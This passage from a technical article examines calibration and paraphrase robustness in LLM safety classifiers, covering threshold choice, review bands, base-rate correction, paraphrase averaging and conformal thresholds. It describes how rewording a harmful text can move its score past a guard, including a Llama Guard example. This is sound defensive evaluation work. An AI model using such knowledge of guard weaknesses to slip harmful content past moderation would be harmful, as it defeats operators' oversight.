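| Granite Guardian | 70.1–82.3 | 11.8–25.8% | 14.0 points |
| ShieldGemma | 35.3–74.6 | 11.9–19.8% | 0 points |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 12.6% | 0.4 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 12.7% | 13.2 points |
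| Qwen3Guard | 80.0–82.8 | 13.8–16.6% | 42.4 points |

LLaDA-Guard did well on all three measures and Qwen3Guard was inconsistent and less well calibrated, but the guards between them show no pattern linking consistency to calibration. For the best-calibrated size of each guard, the rank correlation between ECE and the rise in "unsafe" verdicts is only about 0.07. WildGuard was highly accurate and fairly well calibrated, but its verdicts changed a lot.

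The test is a limited measure of consistency. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate instructions for prompts and responses, which largely prevents this error. All the responses are safe, so a guard that labels nearly everything safe will also pass, and ShieldGemma misses many unsafe texts. The test also measures net change, so verdicts that switch in opposite directions cancel out.

Hu reworded the instructions for four of his general models on three benchmarks, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's more common type of error, false alarms or misses, stayed the same. Swapping the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the more common type in four cases, all with Gemma or OLMo. Apart from the 32B Qwen, these two had the lowest ECE on token probabilities, so good calibration did not protect them from an irrelevant change in the answer format. Hu did not count how many individual decisions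 changed.

The closest test on individual decisions concerns question answering. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measures how six language models respond to small changes in the wording of French questions. For most of the answers that changed from right to wrong, the probabilities of the two most likely options were close before the edit, so confidence on the original question helped predict which answers would change. Similarly, images that are easy to attack lie near the decision boundary.

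The best temperature stayed about the same on altered questions, so calibration hardly changed overall, but it sometimes changed within narrower ranges of confidence. On questions where Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, its average confidence was about 46% for both the original and the heavily altered questions, but its accuracy was 51% on the originals and 34% on the altered ones.

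## Checking and using a safety classifier's confidence score

In this section, a safety classifier's score is its estimated probability that a text is harmful. Operators use it to block or allow content at a fixed threshold, to send doubtful cases to reviewers, or to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Each use depends on a different property of the score.

| Use | Requirement | Example of failure |
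|---|---|---|
| Block above a fixed threshold | Stable ranking near the threshold | A rewording moves a harmful text from 0.55 to 0.45 |
| Review a middle band | Few confident errors | A harmful text scores 0.05, so nobody reviews it |
| Estimate risk | Calibrated probabilities | Only 60% of texts scored at 0.9 are harmful |

A fixed threshold does not need calibrated probabilities. If harmful texts reliably score higher than harmless ones, developers can use labelled data to find a cutoff with acceptable error rates, even if a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 20% risk that the text is harmful. Calibration matters when the cutoff is calculated from how bad each type of error is. If allowing a harmful text is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is better whenever the risk exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

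A sensible order for the checks is:

1. Label a sample of inputs from the intended use.
2. Compare scores with outcomes, keeping the sign of each gap, by class and by score range.
3. Count paraphrase flips at the deployed threshold, over all inputs.
4. Count confident errors.
5. Repeat these measurements on shifted data.

Calibration comes before paraphrase flips because recalibration can lead the operator to change the threshold.

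### Labelled data from the intended use

A guard's ECE can differ several-fold between benchmarks, so published results can't replace labels from the operator's own traffic. The sample must also be large enough in each score range that matters. Suppose an operator believes that 99% of decisions in one range are right and wants to confirm this to within one percentage point. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

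$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.99\times 0.01}{0.01^2}\approx 380$$

The figure of 380 is a minimum, because the formula is inaccurate when errors are rare. If four of the 380 decisions are wrong, an exact interval for the accuracy runs from 97.3% to 99.7%. Raising the lower end to 98% takes about 800 cases.

All 380 cases must fall in the chosen score range. If 5% of traffic falls in that range, a random sample needs about 7,600 texts to include 380 from it. Labeling a fixed number of texts from each range and then weighting the ranges by their share of traffic requires fewer labels.

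Fitting a temperature takes fewer labels than checking the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioners' guide drafted partly with language models, recommends 50 to 200 labelled examples from the new domain, which may be enough to fit the temperature because it is a single number. But in a bin of 20 cases at 0.9 confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. Roitman advises recalibration when the expected calibration error (ECE) exceeds that same value.

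### When harmful texts are rare

Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, while real traffic may be 1% harmful. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on the balanced set, so the odds that such a text is harmful are 9 to 1. Adjusting for the new share of harmful texts gives odds of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}=\frac{1}{11}$$

The risk is therefore 1/12, or about 8%. At the 10-to-1 ratio above, the operator should allow this text despite its score of 0.9. A text in this traffic would need a score of 0.9989 to have a 90% risk.

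The correction subtracts a constant, about 4.6, from every logit. Temperature scaling cannot do this, but Platt scaling can learn the correction from labelled data because it fits both a multiplier and a constant to the logits.

The calculation assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless texts change, not the kinds of text within each group. Adjusting for the base rate also does not repair a score that was already miscalibrated. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, simulated changes in proportions by resampling labelled test sets. On a hate-speech dataset, the commercial decision model Jev had an ECE of 0.279 before the shift. A correction that estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data lowered ECE under the shift by only 1.8 points, while recalibration on labelled data lowered it much further.

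### Calibration by class and score range

Suppose an operator labels 2,400 texts. The classifier gives 400 of them an average score of 0.86, and 300 of those (75%) are harmful. It gives the other 2,000 an average score of 0.03, and 100 of those (5%) are harmful. The scores overstate the risk by 11 percentage points in the upper group and understate it by 2 points in the lower group. ECE on the harm score is only 0.035, and it does not show whether the scores are too high or too low in either group.

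The smaller gap may matter more, because a threshold of 0.5 would let through all 100 harmful texts in the lower group, where the scores predict only 60. Signed gaps for each range reveal this underestimate, and the operator should calculate them separately for texts the classifier labels harmful and those it labels harmless.

Grouping texts by their true label does not test calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives some harmful texts low scores, so the average score of harmful texts is below 1. For texts grouped this way, the useful figures are the share of harmful texts the classifier misses and the share of harmless texts it flags.

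The operator should also report the Brier score or the log loss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, uses these two as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

### Calibrated scores that separate poorly

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless for deciding which cases to automate. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways to estimate whether a language model's answer was right. Answers above a confidence threshold would be sent automatically, and the rest would go to a person.

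The self-score is a probability that the model writes alongside its answer. Laya is a separate decision model, and token probability is the average probability of the words in the answer. The trained head is a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. The last two columns give the share of answers that can be automated using each score at a given accuracy. Without selection, 81% of the answers were right.

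| Score | ECE | Resolution | ROC-AUC | Automated at 90% accuracy | Automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

The self-score took only eight values and clustered near the model's overall accuracy. This kept its ECE low, but right and wrong answers received similar scores. The trained head had three times the ECE but could automate most of the work at 95% accuracy. Platt scaling then cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking. Rescaling can't fix the self-score's poor separation of right and wrong answers.

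The comparison favours the head in one respect, because the head was trained on labelled answers and the self-score was not. One small language model produced all the answers, and about 98% of them came from a single reading-comprehension dataset. Alves and Vermeersch work for a consultancy that sells AI services. They suggest training such a head on safety labels but did not test this.

The corresponding check for a safety classifier is to sort labelled texts by confidence and measure how the error rate falls as the least confident decisions are sent to review.

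### Paraphrase flips over all inputs

The operator should count flips at the threshold actually in use, on a sample that represents all inputs, and not within bands of scores.

The overall flip rate also depends on the share of texts that are harmful. If rewording flips the label of 40% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones, the overall rate is 20.5% on a balanced test set but only 1.4% on a set where 1% of texts are harmful. The lower figure describes ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how easily a user could reword a harmful text until it passes. An operator therefore needs both the overall rate and the rate for harmful texts, measured with the same number of paraphrases per original.

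People should check whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, both in the pairs that flip and in some that do not.

### Confident errors and the review band

Suppose the operator allows texts scored below 0.3, blocks those above 0.7 and sends the rest to reviewers. A harmful text scores 0.9, and a paraphrase of it scores 0.1. The classifier blocks the original and allows the paraphrase, and no reviewer sees either because both scores fall outside the review range.

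Rewording can cause such jumps in real guards' scores. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, the 8B Llama Guard gave a harm score of 0.74 to a sentence calling for people with mental disabilities to be kept apart from society. It gave 0.13 to a formal rewording that recommended separating them for their own protection. After paraphrase training, the scores were 0.91 and 0.75, so a system using this band's upper limit would block both sentences.

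Temperature scaling can bring such pairs into the band, but it also sends many other texts to review. With $T=5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.61 and 0.39, so both texts go to review, along with every text that originally scored between about 0.014 and 0.986.

A direct measure is the share of original inputs with a paraphrase that scores on the opposite side of the review band. The operator should also count confident errors, meaning wrong decisions outside the band, as a share of all inputs. If nearly all of a guard's scores are close to 0 or 1, almost nothing reaches reviewers, so most errors will be confident ones.

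Reviewers who see only the middle band will never find these errors. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers. This takes many labels when errors are rare. If a random sample of 3,000 allowed texts contains no harmful ones, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.1% of allowed texts are harmful.

### Repeating the checks under shift

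Shifted data might include texts from a later month, responses from a new chatbot, unfamiliar languages or known jailbreaks. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found calibration can degrade under shift even where accuracy partly holds. Embedding drift can also destroy accuracy while confidence stays high, so accuracy needs checking as well.

When the data shift, a confidence score's ranking of answers can remain more reliable than a fixed threshold. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their trained head to six new datasets, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Choosing a threshold on the new data restored 95% accuracy but reduced the share of answers automated from 62.1% to 20.7%.

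*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, for a classifier that judges whether a video-language model has enough evidence to answer. On an external benchmark, accuracy was 13.8% at the old threshold and 86.8% at one chosen on the new data. These figures add up to about 100%, so the new threshold may only give nearly every case the opposite label. High accuracy after resetting a threshold therefore does not by itself show that the scores still separate the classes.

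A correction fitted on one kind of data can also worsen calibration on another. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a temperature fitted on synthetic data lowered a compressed decision model's ECE from 9.8% to 4.8% on other synthetic sets but raised it from 6.6% to 10.2% on public benchmarks.

### Recalibration after robustness training

Robustness training changes a classifier's scores, so a temperature fitted before training may no longer be suitable. For the smaller Llama Guard, the fitted temperature fell from 5.00 to 2.82 after paraphrase training. A raw confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.69 with the old temperature and 0.80 with the new one.

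The operator should finish training, freeze the model, refit the correction on held-out labelled data and then choose the threshold again. The operator should measure the final error rates on another held-out set, because a threshold can fit chance features of the data used to choose it. In the gated-automation study, a threshold set for 97% accuracy with one text-based method gave only 94.2% on data not used to set it.

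### Averaging over paraphrases at run time

An operator who cannot retrain a guard can make its scores more stable by averaging them over paraphrases. A language model writes several paraphrases of each incoming text, the guard scores every version, and the operator uses the mean. Suppose a user words a harmful text so that it scores 0.1, but four paraphrases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The mean is 0.68, so the text goes to review instead of passing automatically.

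Using four paraphrases means generating four texts and running the guard five times for every input, which raises costs and delays the decision. Averaging only when the original score is near the threshold would save money but miss cases like this one, where that score is far below it. The paraphrasing model can also remove the harmful content, which lowers the average for a text that the guard had scored correctly.

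Averaging pushes scores towards underconfidence, so the operator must recalibrate the averaged score using the same paraphrasing model and number of paraphrases as in deployment. If either changes, the operator must recalibrate again.

Using the highest harm score would catch more harmful texts than using the mean, but it would raise more false alarms. If each version of a harmless text had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of five versions crosses it would be 4.9%.

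### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration limits how often a classifier flags harmless inputs, without requiring its scores to be calibrated probabilities. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to filters for malicious or unwanted email. The operator collects $n$ confirmed harmless examples and compares the score $s(x)$ of each new email with their scores $s_i$:

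$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If nine of 2,000 harmless emails score at least as high as the new one, then $p(x)$ is 10/2,001, or about 0.005. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless emails flags every email with a $p(x)$ of 0.01 or less. This requires at least 99 harmless examples, because $p(x)$ can never be that low with fewer.

A harmless email is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of being flagged, provided that the operator fixes the scoring method beforehand and that the harmless examples and future harmless emails are exchangeable, as when both are random draws from the same source. An operator who changes the model or its prompt needs to score a fresh set of harmless examples.

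The 1% limit on the false-positive rate applies on average over possible calibration sets, not necessarily to each one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) makes this distinction and uses a stricter threshold because its calibration set stays fixed. With 2,000 harmless examples and no tied scores, the ordinary threshold leaves 19 examples above it, and nearly half of all such calibration sets would give a true false-positive rate above 1%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, an exact binomial bound would allow only 12 examples above the threshold. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of bound to select thresholds.

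The guarantee does not cover what share of flagged emails are malicious. In one test, a fine-tuned classifier with an ordinary threshold had a precision of 99.2% when about half the emails were malicious or unwanted. When only 2% were, precision fell to 70.7%. The conformal threshold raised it to 77.6% and prevented 25 false alarms per 10,000 emails.

Coarse scores make the method less useful. When asked for a probability, the older language model Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct values, which left few false-positive rates to choose from. An ordinary threshold chosen on validation data to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 4.0% instead, and temperature scaling did not change any decisions. The table shows results for conformal thresholds on the same scores.

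| Permitted false-positive rate | Measured rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 97.0% |

Raising the limit on the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% had no effect, because no usable cutoff gave a rate between the two. With GPT-4o, another older model, the 1% limit resulted in a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of only 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low for deployment.

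Averaging scores over several runs can provide more possible cutoffs. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs on each email, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. All three runs used the same wording, so the experiment does not show whether averaging also protects against rewording.

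The guarantee on the false-positive rate weakens when harmless inputs differ from those used for calibration. After calibration on harmless emails from one collection, the fine-tuned classifier flagged 2.1% of harmless emails from another, twice the limit. Rewording malicious emails does not affect the guarantee or the false-positive rate, but it can lower recall.

An operator more concerned about missed harm can calibrate on harmful examples instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets its alert threshold this way to limit the share of unsafe flights that receive no early warning. The exchangeability assumption would be harder to defend for a safety classifier, because people trying to get harmful text past it can choose wordings unlike those in the calibration set.
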